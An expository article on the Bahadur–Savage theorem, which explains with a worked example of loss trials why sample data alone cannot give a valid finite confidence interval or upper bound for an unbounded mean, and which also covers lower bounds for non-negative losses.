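# Why data alone cannot give a confidence interval for an unbounded mean

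## Means, confidence intervals and validity for every distribution

In 1956, Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard J. Savage published a proof that, without a known limit on the values or their spread, no method of computing a finite interval from a sample has a guaranteed chance, however small, of containing the true mean for every distribution. This result, the Bahadur–Savage theorem, applies to anyone who measures losses in a limited number of trials and wants an upper limit on the average future loss, such as an auditor sampling invoices or an engineer certifying a machine.

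### A record of trials and the mean behind it

Suppose an engineer runs a system 10,000 times and records the loss in each trial. The loss is $200 in each of 100 trials and zero in the rest. The losses total $20,000, so the sample average is $2 per trial. But the engineer's employer cares about the average loss per use once the system is in service, over far more uses than anyone will test.

A distribution assigns a probability to every value, or range of values, that a trial can produce. For a fair die, each face has probability one sixth. The 10,000 trials form an independent sample if every trial draws from the same distribution and no result changes the probabilities in another, as with repeated rolls of one die. The mean of a distribution is the sum of its values, each multiplied by its probability, which is 3.5 for the die. When the values measure harm, the mean is the expected harm.

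The sample average is $2, but the true mean may differ. If each use causes a $200 loss with probability 1% and never any other loss, the true mean is also $2. If the probability is 0.9%, the true mean is $1.80, and if it is 1.1%, the true mean is $2.20. Either system could easily have produced 100 losses in 10,000 trials. This kind of error shrinks with more trials. The more serious problem is losses that are possible but didn't occur in the trials.

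### How a rare value can carry the mean

We can add another way for the system to fail, with a probability of one in a million per use, and vary the size of the loss it causes.

| Loss that occurs once in a million uses | True mean | Median | Chance that 10,000 trials miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 | $0 | – |
| $1 million | about $3 | $0 | 99% |
| $1 billion | about $1,002 | $0 | 99% |
| $1 trillion | about $1,000,002 | $0 | 99% |

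The last column comes from raising 0.999999 to the power of 10,000, so it depends only on how often the rare loss occurs. The mean also depends on how large the loss is, since the loss adds one millionth of its size to the mean. Raising the loss from $1 million to $1 trillion therefore raises the mean from $3 to $1 million, but doesn't change the chance that the engineer sees only zeros and 200s.

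The blog post *You can't estimate the mean* gives an extreme example, starting with a distribution that always gives zero. Moving 0.001% of the probability to the value 10^85 raises the mean to 10^80, roughly the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. A sample of 1,000 will still be all zeros about 99% of the time.

The median is much less sensitive than the mean to rare, extreme values. It is a value with at least half of the probability at or below it and at least half at or above it. If five people earn $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $50,000 and $860,000, their median income is $40,000 and their mean income is $200,000. Multiplying the top income by ten would raise the mean but leave the median unchanged. In the table, the median loss is $0 in every row because about 99% of uses cause no loss. Raising it above zero would require moving almost half of the total probability, which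 would be obvious in 10,000 trials.

A sample can bound the median without any assumption about the distribution, including how extreme its values can be. A single observation falls below the median with probability at most one half, so ten independent observations all fall below it with probability at most one in 1,024. The largest of ten observations is therefore an upper limit for the median that fails with probability less than one in a thousand.

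*You can't estimate the mean* therefore suggests estimating the median instead. This is sensible for some purposes, such as describing a typical income, but it is poor advice for someone who has to pay for the harm. For the system with the billion-dollar failure, the true median loss is $0, but the expected bill for a million uses is a million times the mean, or roughly $1 billion.

### Confidence intervals and coverage

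A single estimate such as $2 carries no indication of its own error, and a confidence interval is the standard remedy. Jain, Hickernell and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo*, give the usual definition. A confidence interval at level 1 − α for a mean μ is a pair of limits A and B, computed from the sample, such that

Pr(A ≤ μ ≤ B) ≥ 1 − α.

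Here α is the chance of error that the user will tolerate, which is 5% for a 95% interval. The mean is fixed, but the limits would change with the data if the 10,000 trials were run again. The probability on the left is the coverage of the procedure. If an engineer repeated the whole experiment a thousand times and the interval contained the true mean in about 930 of them, the coverage would be about 93%.

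Often only one side of a confidence interval matters. Someone certifying safety, for example, mostly wants an upper confidence bound. This is a number U, computed from the sample, that lies at or above the true mean with the stated probability, as in "the expected loss is at most $3, with 95% confidence". A lower confidence bound lies at or below the true mean with the stated probability, as in "the expected loss is at least $1, with 95% confidence".

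The textbook 95% interval for a large sample is the sample average plus or minus 1.96 times the sample standard deviation (a measure of how widely the values scatter) divided by the square root of the sample size. In the engineer's sample, the standard deviation is about $19.90 and the square root of 10,000 is 100, so the interval runs from about $1.61 to $2.39. If the system really causes a $200 loss once in a hundred uses and no other losses, this recipe's coverage is close to 95%.

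Suppose the engineer uses the same procedure on the system with the billion-dollar failure. In 99% of experiments the rare loss does not occur, and the interval lies near $2, far below the true mean of $1,002. The coverage is therefore about 1%, but the data from those experiments contain no sign of the problem. Coverage depends on both the procedure and the distribution, and the engineer knows only the procedure.

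### What validity for every distribution demands

The solution is to require a guarantee that does not depend on which distribution is the true one. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, start with a class of distributions. For each distribution in the class, they consider the probability that the interval contains that distribution's mean. The coverage level over the class is the smallest of these probabilities (strictly, their greatest lower bound, since there may be no smallest). A 95% interval is valid if its coverage level over the class is at least 95%. For a class that contains both of the engineer's systems, the textbook recipe has a coverage level of at most about 1%.

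Romano and Wolf also require the guarantee to hold for the number of observations in hand. An interval whose coverage only approaches 95% as the sample grows does not qualify. Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch (2025), in *Can we have it all?*, call the stronger property non-asymptotic validity, meaning that coverage is at least the stated level at every sample size and for every distribution in the class. Guarantees about the limit are weaker, and their pointwise and uniform versions differ considerably in strength.

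The difficulty of meeting this demand depends on the class of distributions. Derumigny and colleagues mention a classical success, Student's interval for the mean of a normal distribution (the bell curve), which has exactly the stated coverage at every sample size of at least two. But the mean and standard deviation completely determine a normal distribution, including its extremes. Once the engineer has estimated them from ordinary trials, the bell curve's formula gives a practically zero probability of a billion-dollar loss. A distribution-free, or nonparametric, interval has to be valid over a class that no finite list of numbers can describe, such as all distributions with a finite mean.

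There is a good reason to want a safety certificate to be valid for every distribution. The engineer runs trials because the distribution of losses is unknown, and the rare losses are both the least known and potentially the largest. A certificate that is valid only for systems without rare, enormous losses assumes what the employer wanted to find out. A guarantee that the interval would be right after enough trials does not help either, because the engineer has only 10,000 trials and might need a hundred million.

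Valid finite intervals for the mean exist if we can set a limit on how large a loss a vending machine can cause, because the limit narrows the class of distributions for which the interval must be valid. It is therefore fair to object that an interval need not allow for a trillion-dollar loss, which nobody believes a vending machine can cause. But this objection relies on knowledge about vending machines that did not come from the 10,000 trials. The theorem concerns the case where no such limit is available and the interval must be based on the sample alone.

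Validity alone is easy to achieve, because the interval from minus infinity to plus infinity contains every mean and so has 100% coverage. It is difficult to construct an interval that is both valid and finite in length.

### Tests, size and power

The same problem can also be stated in terms of tests. A test is a rule for rejecting or keeping a hypothesis. Lehmann, in *Some Comments on Large Sample Tests*, defines it as a region of rejection, the set of samples that lead to rejection. For example, a test might reject the hypothesis that the expected loss is $10 or more whenever the average loss in 10,000 trials is below $5. Rejecting this hypothesis means certifying the system.

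The size of a test is its largest probability of rejecting a true hypothesis, and its power is its probability of rejecting a false one. The engineer's rule has a power of practically 100% against the plain system with a mean of $2, because the sample average will almost never reach $5. But its size is at least about 99%. The system with the billion-dollar failure has a mean of $1,002, so the hypothesis is true of it, yet the rule rejects the hypothesis and certifies the system about 99% of the time.

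For comparison, a test could ignore the trials and draw one ball at random from a bag of one red and nineteen white balls, rejecting the hypothesis if the ball is red. Its size and power are both 5%. A test is worth running only if its power is well above its size.

Tests and intervals are interchangeable for this purpose. Given a valid 95% interval, one can test whether the mean equals some number m by rejecting that value whenever it lies outside the interval, and this test has size at most 5%. So if no test about the mean can do better than drawing from the bag of balls, no valid interval can exclude wrong values of the mean more often than such a draw would.

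### The question in 1956

Bahadur (1924–1997) was born in Delhi, earned his doctorate at the University of North Carolina in 1950 and spent most of his career at the University of Chicago. Savage (1917–1971) is best known for *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) and for defending subjective probability, the view that a probability measures a person's degree of belief. Their eight-page paper, *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, appeared in the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics* in 1956.

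Statisticians at the time were studying how far they could relax the assumption of a normal distribution. Hoeffding (1956), in *The Role of Assumptions in Statistical Decisions*, described cases in which allowing a much broader class of distributions makes a procedure almost no worse. For instance, a test of whether two samples come from the same distribution can do without normality under the null hypothesis and still be about as powerful in large samples as the standard normal-theory test. But Hoeffding also pointed out that if the assumptions are weakened far enough, every rule may have a worst case at least as bad as that of a rule that ignores the observations.

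One of Hoeffding's examples uses only normal distributions, and George Dantzig had proved a version of it in 1940. If the standard deviation is unknown and may be arbitrarily large, no test on a fixed number of observations can be relied on to distinguish a mean of 0 from a mean of 1, because with a large enough spread the two distributions nearly coincide. Student's interval is still finite and valid in this case, because a large spread in a normal distribution shows up in the sample and widens the interval.

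Bahadur and Savage asked whether the mean still has an "effective" confidence interval once we drop the assumption of normality too, and lose the link it gave between the values in a sample and the values missing from it. Romano and Wolf explain that "effective" meant not too big. No such interval exists. Romano and Wolf note that this is true even if we allow only distributions whose moments (the averages of the value, its square, its cube and so on) are all finite, so the failure does not come from pathological cases in which the mean barely exists.

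The result still limits work on distribution-free methods. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) cite it in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* as their reason for mostly restricting a chapter on averages to bounded outcomes. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) describes it as the obstacle to inference about a mean without structural restrictions.

*Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) restates the 1956 argument to show how little the sample contributes. Suppose the engineer already knows that the true mean is either $2 or $1,002. Even then, if the class of distributions allows rare losses of any size, no test can effectively distinguish between the two.

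## The Bahadur–Savage theorem and its proof

The theorem states that, over any class of distributions that meets three conditions, no test of the mean has power above its size, and no valid confidence interval for the mean is reliably finite. The proof works by mixing a rare, enormous value into a distribution, which changes the distribution only very slightly.

### The three conditions

As Chen sets them out, the conditions are:

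1. Every distribution in the class has a finite mean.
2. Every real number is the mean of some distribution in the class.
3. Every mixture of two distributions in the class is also in the class.

The first condition, that the mean is finite, ensures that there is a mean to estimate. This assumption helps the statistician, because data cannot establish it. Hawkins (1997), in *Can the finiteness of a mean be tested?*, showed that no test can reliably distinguish continuous distributions of nonnegative values with a finite mean from those with an infinite one, even if the experimenter can use the data to decide when to stop sampling. Bahadur and Savage showed that confidence intervals for the mean fail even when it is assumed to be finite.

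The second condition rules out a known limit on the values. If the engineer knew that no use could cost more than $1,000, the class would contain no distribution with a mean of $2,000, and the theorem would not apply. "Every real number" includes the negative ones, so in this section a loss may be negative, meaning that the use made money. (If losses are never negative, the argument still works for upper bounds, which are what the engineer wants.)

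The third condition is that any mixture of two allowed distributions is also allowed. A mixture draws from one distribution with probability 1 − ε and from another with probability ε. For the engineer, this means that if two kinds of system are possible, so is one that nearly always behaves like the first and very occasionally like the second. Normal distributions meet the first two conditions but not this one, so the theorem does not rule out Student's interval for a normal mean. For example, mixing a bell curve centred on 0 with a narrow one centred on 100 gives a curve with two humps, which is not normal.

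Many well-behaved classes meet all three conditions, including the distributions with finite variance and, as Romano and Wolf mention, those whose moments are all finite. Even the class of distributions that take only finitely many values meets them. Each distribution in that class has a largest possible value, so the theorem doesn't depend on infinitely long tails, but no single limit holds for the whole class. Requiring smooth distributions doesn't avoid the theorem either, since the finite mixtures of bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 also meet the conditions.

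### The mixture in numbers

The engineer's plain system causes a $200 loss in 1% of uses and no loss in the rest, so its mean is $2. Now mix in a loss of $100 million with probability 1 in 100,000. The new mean is

0.99999 × $2 + 0.00001 × $100,000,000 ≈ $1,002.

The chance that 10,000 trials all miss the addition is

(1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.905.

In those 90.5% of experiments, every trial is a draw from the plain system, so the records have exactly the same distribution as records of the plain system. Any analysis of them will therefore give the same results with the same frequencies as it would for the plain system.

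This limits how often any safe test can certify the plain system. Suppose the employer tolerates a 5% risk of certifying a system whose expected loss is $1,000 or more. Let q be the probability that the engineer's rule certifies the plain system. When the engineer tests the mixture instead, 90.5% of experiments contain only draws from the plain system, and in these the rule certifies with probability q. The rule therefore certifies the mixture with probability at least 0.905 × q. Since this may not exceed 5%, q is at most 5% ÷ 0.905, or about 5.53%. Any rule that meets the 5% limit for this one mixture will fail to certify the plain system, whose expected loss is $2, at least 94% of the time.

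Making the added loss rarer and larger in proportion leaves the mean where it was and lowers the ceiling.

| Probability of the added loss | Size of the added loss | Mean | Chance that 10,000 trials miss it | Highest power of a 5% test against the plain system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | about $1,002 | 90.5% | 5.53% |
| 1 in 10 million | $10 billion | about $1,002 | 99.9% | 5.005% |
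| 1 in 1 billion | $1 trillion | about $1,002 | 99.999% | 5.00005% |

A valid test must have a false rejection rate of at most 5% under all of these mixtures and the even rarer ones that the table leaves out. Its power against the plain system is therefore at most 5%, no better than a draw from the bag of balls.

A record without the $100 million loss is very weak evidence for the plain system. It is 0.905 times as probable under the mixture as under the plain system, so it favours the plain system by a factor of about 1.1. For the mixture in the second row, the factor is 1.001.

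### The lemma

The general argument replaces the engineer's two systems with arbitrary distributions, and the certification rule with any bounded statistic, meaning any number computed from the sample that always stays within some fixed range. The simplest example is a test, which equals 1 if the sample leads to rejection and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability of rejection.

For each number m, let S(m) be the largest expected value of the statistic under any distribution in the class with mean m, and let I(m) be the smallest (strictly, the least upper bound and the greatest lower bound). The lemma, Theorem I in Chen's notes, is that neither S(m) nor I(m) depends on m.

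To prove the theorem, let φ be the statistic rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let n be the number of observations, and let m and m′ be any two different means.

1. Choose a distribution P with mean m under which the expected value of φ is within a tiny amount δ of S(m). One exists by the definition of S(m).
2. Choose a small probability ε and calculate h = m + (m′ − m)/ε. By the second condition, the class contains a distribution H with mean h.
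3. Let G be the mixture that draws from P with probability 1 − ε and from H with probability ε. By the third condition, G is in the class. Its mean is (1 − ε)m + εh, which equals m′.
4. With probability (1 − ε)^n, all n observations from G are draws from P. The statistic is never negative, so the remaining cases cannot lower its expected value. Under G, the expected value of φ is therefore at least (1 − ε)^n × (S(m) − δ).
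5. Since G has mean m′, S(m′) is at least as large as this number. As ε shrinks towards zero, (1 − ε)^n approaches 1. As δ shrinks too, the number approaches S(m). Hence S(m′) ≥ S(m).
6. The same steps with m and m′ exchanged give S(m) ≥ S(m′), so the two are equal.
7. Applying the result to 1 − φ, which is largest where φ is smallest, shows that I(m) = I(m′).

With m = 2, m′ = 1,002 and ε = 0.00001, the second step gives h = 100,000,002. This is the $100 million loss from the example plus the $2 needed to make the mean exactly $1,002.

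No number of trials is large enough for the whole class, because once the engineer has fixed the number of trials n, we can choose an ε that is small compared with 1/n. A million trials would very probably reveal the $100 million loss in the example. But the class also contains a mixture with a $10 billion loss that has a probability of 1 in 10 million, and there is a 90% chance that this loss won't appear in a million trials.

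The lemma is consistent with learning a great deal from data. For example, suppose a statistic equals 1 if more than half of the trials cause a loss and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is practically 0 for the plain system and 1 for a system that loses $5 in every use, so it distinguishes those two systems. But it cannot distinguish a mean of $2 from a mean of $1,002, because distributions with either mean can produce a loss in almost every trial or in almost none.

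### Power never exceeds size

Let φ be a test's probability of rejecting the hypothesis given the sample. If the hypothesis is that the mean equals some number, the size of the test is the largest expected value of φ over distributions with that mean. By the lemma, the largest expected value is the same over distributions with any other mean, so the power against every alternative is at most the size. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* gives the corresponding statement for one-sided hypotheses, such as "the expected loss is $1,000 or more", over the class of all distributions with a finite mean.

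Conversely, a test that has 80% power against even one distribution in the class has a size of at least 80%. If a rule certifies the plain system four times out of five, then some system with an unacceptable expected loss will pass almost as often.

A test can do worse than drawing a ball from the bag, since its power may fall below its size for some distributions. Bahadur and Savage's first corollary concerns tests that avoid this by meeting one of two reasonable requirements. A "similar" test rejects with probability exactly α under every distribution for which the hypothesis is true. A "somewhere unbiased" test rejects with probability at most α when the hypothesis is true and, for at least one other value of the mean, with probability at least α under every distribution with that mean. In both cases the lemma implies that the smallest and largest rejection probabilities are equal, so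 the test rejects with probability exactly α under every distribution in the class, as a random draw would.

*Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (2016) describes a more general problem, which arises whenever distributions that satisfy a test's hypothesis come arbitrarily close to a distribution that violates it. For the mean, swapping the hypothesis and the alternative doesn't help, because distributions with any other mean come arbitrarily close to any given distribution. The engineer can neither certify that the expected loss is below $1,000 nor, if losses can be negative, prove that it is above $1.

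### What a valid interval has to contain

For intervals, choose a number m and let φ be the probability that the interval contains m, given the sample. If the interval is valid at level 1 − α, the expected value of φ is at least 1 − α under every distribution with mean m. By the lemma, the smallest expected value of φ over distributions with a given mean is the same for every mean. A valid interval therefore contains m with probability at least 1 − α under every distribution in the class, whether or not m is the true mean.

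For the plain system, a valid 95% interval must therefore include $1,002 with probability at least 95%, although the true mean is $2. The same is true of a trillion dollars and minus a trillion dollars.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* derives from this that the interval's expected length is infinite. The expected length is the integral, over the number line, of the probability that the interval covers each point. That probability is at least 1 − α everywhere, so the integral is infinite. The proof there also covers confidence sets made of several separate pieces, and it measures how close the two distributions are by their total variation distance.

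A valid 95% interval is infinite in at least 95% of experiments. This is a stronger result than infinite expected length, which an interval could have even if it were usually short and only occasionally enormous. A finite interval has an upper end, so the probability that the interval is finite and contains m falls towards zero as m grows. But the interval contains m with probability at least 95% however large m is. Infinite intervals must therefore account for nearly all of that 95% when m is large, and for all of it in the limit.

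A procedure that ignores the trials reaches this limit. The engineer draws from the bag of one red and nineteen white balls and reports "between $2 and $3" if the ball is red, or the whole number line if it is white. The reported interval contains the true mean at least 95% of the time for every distribution, and it is finite 5% of the time. No analysis of the 10,000 trials can give a valid interval that is finite more often.

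Lowering the confidence level does not solve the problem. An interval with 1% coverage may be finite in up to 99% of experiments, but its guarantee depends on the other 1%, in which it is infinite. The third corollary in Chen's notes covers intervals that are never infinite. Suppose a recipe always gives an interval with a finite upper end for the plain system, whatever it does for other systems. Let c be its smallest coverage over the class. The recipe is then valid at level c, so its intervals for the plain system contain any given number m with probability at least c. But these intervals all have a finite upper end, so that probability falls to zero as m grows, and c must be zero. The textbook interval is finite for every sample, so its worst-case coverage is zero whatever level its user aims at.

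A statistician might design an interval that is infinite when the sample shows any sign of trouble, such as being very scattered, and finite otherwise. By the corollary, this interval loses its guarantee for the whole class if it is certain to be finite under even one distribution in the class.

### Finding a system on which a given interval fails

A short proof in *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) can be adapted to show how to make any particular confidence interval method fail. It starts with the interval the method gives when every observation is zero. Suppose that interval is $0 to $1 after 10,000 trials without a loss.

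We can construct a system whose mean loss lies outside this interval, say at $10, but which still has a 90% chance of 10,000 clean trials. Its probability of loss per use must be 1 − 0.9^(1/10,000), or about 1 in 94,900, so a mean of $10 requires each loss to be about $949,000. In 90% of experiments on this system, the engineer sees only zeros and reports an interval that ends at $1, so the coverage is at most 10%.

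If we instead start from a 99% chance of clean trials, the loss is about $9.95 million and occurs once in 995,000 uses. The mean is again $10, and the coverage is now at most 1%. Losses of this size and frequency are realistic for some industrial accidents.

A wider interval doesn't solve the problem. If the recipe gives $0 to $1,000 for a clean record, the engineer's critic can raise the mean to $10,000 by multiplying the loss by a thousand. The probability of the loss stays the same, so the chance of a clean record does too.

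The 1956 paper's second theorem states the same limitation in terms of probabilities instead of means. It concerns confidence bands for the distribution function, the curve that gives the probability of a value at or below each number x. A 95% band is a pair of curves, computed from the sample, that enclose the whole distribution function with probability at least 95%. *A New Approach to Tests and Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (2014) proves a modified version for classes of distributions that contain all mixtures and all shifted copies of their members. For any ε between 0 and 1, the upper curve of a valid 1 − α band computed from n observations falls below ε somewhere with probability at most α/(1 − ε)^n.

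That version is about unusually low values, but the mirror-image argument covers high ones. With 10,000 trials, α = 5% and ε = 1 in 100,000, the limit is 5.53%, as in the first row of the table. So whatever the true distribution in such a class, a valid band has at most a 5.53% chance of showing, for any loss level at all, that larger losses have a probability below 1 in 100,000, and the $100 million mixture needs no more than that probability for its extreme loss.

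### The error of an estimate

Bahadur and Savage's fourth corollary shows that an engineer who gives up on intervals also cannot report the sample average of $2 with a guaranteed estimate of its typical error.

If the engineer estimates the mean by the sample average of 10,000 trials, the estimate for the plain system is off by about 16 cents on average. For the mixture with the $100 million loss, the estimate is about $2 in 90.5% of experiments, which is $1,000 too low. If the rare loss occurs once, it adds $10,000 to the sample average and makes the estimate $9,000 too high. Over all experiments on the mixture, the estimate is off by about $1,810 on average. But in 90.5% of them, the engineer's record could just as well have come from the plain system, where the average error is about 16 cents.

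The corollary extends this to every estimator M. For any number S computed from the data, the probability that S exceeds the expected error of M has no positive lower bound that holds for every distribution in the class. The notes call the expected error "uncontrollable".

Suppose, for contradiction, that such an S existed and exceeded the expected error at least 95% of the time. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds ten times its average with probability at most 10%, so the actual error of M is at most ten times the expected error in at least 90% of experiments. Both bounds hold in at least 85% of experiments, and whenever they do, the true mean lies between M − 10S and M + 10S. This interval would be finite and have at least 85% coverage for every distribution, which the third corollary excludes. If the guarantee for S were only 1%, the same argument with a multiplier of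 200 would still give a positive coverage of at least 0.5%.

The error need not be measured in dollars. Chen's version allows any penalty that is bounded below and grows without limit as the estimate moves away from the mean in at least one direction. Examples include squared error and one-sided penalties that count only underestimates.

The sample average is still an unbiased estimate of the mean for both the plain system and the mixture, so its errors would average out over many repetitions of the experiment. But the engineer cannot tell from the record how large the error in this particular estimate is likely to be.

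### Randomised procedures and flexible stopping

The lemma already covers procedures that use chance. If a test tosses a coin in doubtful cases, φ is the probability of rejection given the sample, which still lies between 0 and 1. The lemma covers intervals with randomly chosen ends for the same reason. Randomisation cannot help because, given the same record, the coin lands heads with the same probability whether the trials came from the plain system or from the mixture.

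Bahadur and Savage also let the data determine the number of trials. The engineer could, for example, stop early if the results look harmless and continue if they look suspicious. In their set-up, the experimenter makes observations one at a time and decides after each one, possibly at random, whether to make another. The only requirement is that sampling ends with probability 1 under every distribution in the class.

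The proof needs one change, because the sample size n is now a random number N. The chance that all observations come from P is (1 − ε)^N, which could be small if N is huge. But sampling from P ends with probability 1, so there is some number k that N exceeds only with a tiny probability. If we choose ε small compared with 1/k, then (1 − ε)^N is close to 1 in nearly all experiments, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

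Flexibility is of little use because a plan can respond only to what has already happened in the trials. Suppose the engineer stops after 10,000 trials if no loss has exceeded $200, and otherwise continues to 10 million. The engineer would learn a good deal from 10 million trials about a loss that occurs once in 100,000 uses. But for the mixture, the rare loss doesn't occur in the first 10,000 trials in 90.5% of experiments, so the engineer stops without having seen it.

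The theorem applies to any experiment that must eventually stop sampling and give an answer. The requirement to stop is essential. An experimenter who could sample forever would learn the mean exactly, since the sample average converges to the mean whenever the mean is finite.

The same limit applies to sequential methods such as confidence sequences. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each observation, that stays valid even if the analyst stops as soon as the results look convincing. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) cites the 1956 paper as the formal reason confidence sequences need stronger assumptions about the distribution's moments or tails than their large-sample counterparts do.

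### Where a second stage of sampling does help

The failure of flexible sampling here is less obvious than it may seem, because it had solved a similar-looking problem a decade before Bahadur and Savage's paper. That problem was to find a confidence interval of fixed width for the mean of a normal distribution with an unknown standard deviation, for example one that gives the mean to within $1. Student's interval is valid for such distributions, but its width varies with the sample.

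It is impossible to guarantee an estimate of the mean to within $1 from a fixed number of observations, because the standard deviation may be so large that the sample average will usually miss the mean by far more than that. Dantzig (1940), in *On the Non-Existence of Tests of "Student's" Hypothesis*, had already shown that the same problem affects hypothesis tests.

In 1945 Charles Stein found a way around this by sampling in two stages. The statistician takes a first sample, calculates its standard deviation s, and uses s to decide how many further observations to make. For a 95% interval that extends a distance d on either side of the average, the total number of observations must be at least

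(t × s / d)²,

where t is a multiplier from Student's distribution that depends on the size of the first sample. Suppose the first sample has 20 observations and s is $20. The multiplier is then 2.093, and an interval of plus or minus $1 takes 1,753 observations in total. If s is $200, it takes about 175,000. The final interval is the average of all the observations plus or minus $1, and it contains the true mean with probability at least 95%, whatever the true standard deviation is.

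The guarantee is exact because the normal distribution has a special property: the standard deviation of a sample is statistically independent of its average, so using s to choose the second sample doesn't distort the average. *On Confidence Intervals of Given Length for the Mean* (Weiss, 1955) studied a broad family of such two-sample plans and showed that the interval should be centred on the average of all the observations from both stages.

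Stein's method leaves the size of the first sample open, and a poor choice can greatly increase the number of observations needed. With only two observations in the first stage, the multiplier rises from 2.093 to 12.706, and the same s of $20 would require about 64,600 observations instead of 1,753. In *A Method for Selecting the Size of the Initial Sample*, Moshman (1958) recommends a large first sample as the cautious choice when the statistician knows nothing about the variance.

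Better designs reduce the number of extra observations much further. If the standard deviation were known to be $20, an interval of plus or minus $1 would take 1,537 observations. Simons (1968), in *On the Cost of not Knowing the Variance*, showed that when the variance is unknown, a suitable procedure needs, on average, at most a fixed number of additional observations. That number depends on the confidence level but not on the mean, the variance or the width of the interval. Not knowing the spread of a normal distribution therefore matters little when the sample size can vary.

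Stein's method works because the spread of a normal distribution can be estimated from 20 observations and determines how often extreme values occur. The method breaks down once the class of distributions includes mixtures that move the mean while almost always leaving the first 20 observations unchanged. Suppose losses usually follow a normal distribution with a mean of $2 and a standard deviation of $20, but each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being $100 million instead. The first 20 observations will almost certainly not include the rare loss, so s will be around $20. The method then requires about 1,750 observations, and there is about a 98% chance that none of them is the rare loss. In that case, the interval runs from roughly $1 to $3, although the true mean is about $1,002.

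## Why a non-negative loss has a lower bound but no upper one

The Bahadur–Savage theorem rules out both upper and lower bounds because it allows a single use to gain or lose any amount. Most measures of harm, such as a repair bill, an insurance claim or a number of injuries, cannot be negative. Once the engineer knows that no loss is negative, the trials can give a valid lower bound for the mean, and often a good one, but they still cannot give a valid upper bound.

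### Rare events can raise the mean but hardly lower it

A $100 million loss with probability 1 in 100,000 was enough to raise the plain system's mean from $2 to about $1,002. To lower the mean from $2 to $1 with an equally rare addition, the added value would have to be

$2 + ($1 − $2) ÷ 0.00001 = −$99,998.

One use in 100,000 would have to earn the owner nearly $100,000. If losses can't be negative, the addition can at best cause no loss, which lowers the mean only from $2 to $1.99998.

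Mixing non-negative losses into a distribution with probability ε leaves at least a fraction 1 − ε of the original mean. Halving the plain system's mean this way requires an ε of one half, which reduces the share of uses that cause losses from 1% to 0.5%. Such a system would cause about 50 losses in 10,000 trials, and the chance of 100 or more is below one in a billion.

### Why a valid upper bound is almost always infinite

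Chen's notes on the 1956 paper show that data alone cannot give a useful upper bound on the mean of a non-negative loss. The mixture argument still works for upper bounds because it needs only positive additions. An added loss can raise the mean of any distribution P to any larger number M and still be so rare that it almost never occurs in the trials. An upper bound that is valid at level 1 − α must therefore be at least M with probability at least 1 − α, even when the trials come from P. This holds for every M, so under P the bound is infinite with probability at least 1 − α.

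A machine that cannot cause any loss always produces a record of 10,000 zeros, so a rule that uses no randomness always gives the same upper bound on its expected loss. If the rule is valid, that bound must be infinite, and this is true however long the record of zeros is.

### Markov's inequality for a single loss

A single observed loss gives a lower bound on the mean. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative loss is more than 20 times its mean with probability at most 5%. If the probability were higher, those large losses alone would contribute more than the whole mean. So in at least 95% of cases, the mean is at least one twentieth of the observed loss. For an error rate α, the lower bound is α times the observed loss.

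If the single trial causes a $200 loss, the 95% lower bound is $10, which is too high for the plain system, whose mean is $2. But the plain system causes a loss in only 1% of uses. In the other 99% the bound is $0, which is correct, so the coverage is 99%.

A higher bound would not be valid. Suppose the engineer reported $12 after a $200 loss. A system that loses $200 in 5.5% of uses has a mean loss of $11, so the report would be wrong 5.5% of the time. Gaffke's *Nonparametric one-sided testing for the mean and related extremum problems* states the result in terms of tests: for one observation, a single non-randomised test is at least as powerful as every other against every alternative.

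Markov's inequality also applies to the sample average, which is non-negative and has the same mean as each loss. The engineer's average of $2 gives a lower bound of 5% of $2, or $0.10. More trials don't improve this bound, because the inequality doesn't use their independence. An average of $2 over a million trials would also give $0.10.

### Capping the loss at a level chosen in advance

To use the independence, the engineer can choose a level before testing, say $200, and count every larger loss as $200. The capped losses lie between $0 and $200, so the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to them. A valid lower bound for their mean is also valid for the true mean, because capping can't raise the mean.

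The capped mean is at least $200 times the probability that a use costs $200 or more. In the experiment, 100 of the 10,000 trials cost that much. If the probability were 0.842%, a count of 100 or more would occur in 5% of experiments. By a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, 0.842% is therefore the 95% lower bound for the probability. Multiplying it by $200 gives a lower bound of $1.68 for the capped mean.

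The bound depends heavily on the level. A level of $100 gives only $0.84, and $1,000 gives $0 because no loss was that large. The engineer can't try several levels on the data and report the highest bound, because that would favour levels whose bounds were too high by chance. But the engineer can split the 5% error rate among levels chosen in advance. With five levels at 1% each, the highest of the five bounds is valid at 95% confidence, and it is at least $1.57 if $200 is one of the levels.

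The lower bound also depends on the method used to bound the capped mean. Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound for values in a known range, subtracts $2.45 from the sample average of $2 here. The resulting lower bound is negative, so it adds nothing to the bound of zero we already have from the loss being non-negative.

### Gaffke's bound

In 2005 Gaffke, in *Three test statistics for a nonparametric one-sided hypothesis on the mean*, proposed a statistic that needs no level at all. For losses x₁, …, xₙ and the hypothesis that the mean is at most θ, it is

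K = Pr(x₁D₁ + x₂D₂ + … + xₙDₙ ≤ θ).

In this formula, the losses are fixed and only the n + 1 weights, D₀ to Dₙ, are random. The weights are non-negative, add up to 1 and are uniformly distributed over all such combinations (the Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1). The test rejects the hypothesis if K is at most α. The corresponding lower bound for the mean is the α-quantile of the weighted sum, the value below which the sum falls with probability α.

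Cutting a stick of length 1 at n random points gives n + 1 pieces, whose lengths serve as weights. Each of the n losses gets one piece, and an extra observation of zero gets the remaining piece, D₀. The weighted average of these n + 1 values changes with each new set of random cuts. The 95% lower bound is the 5th percentile of the averages over many repetitions.

The weights are random because each observed loss may represent more or less of the true distribution than its share of the sample. The extra zero represents whatever the sample missed, and its value is zero because no other possible loss would lower the mean as much.

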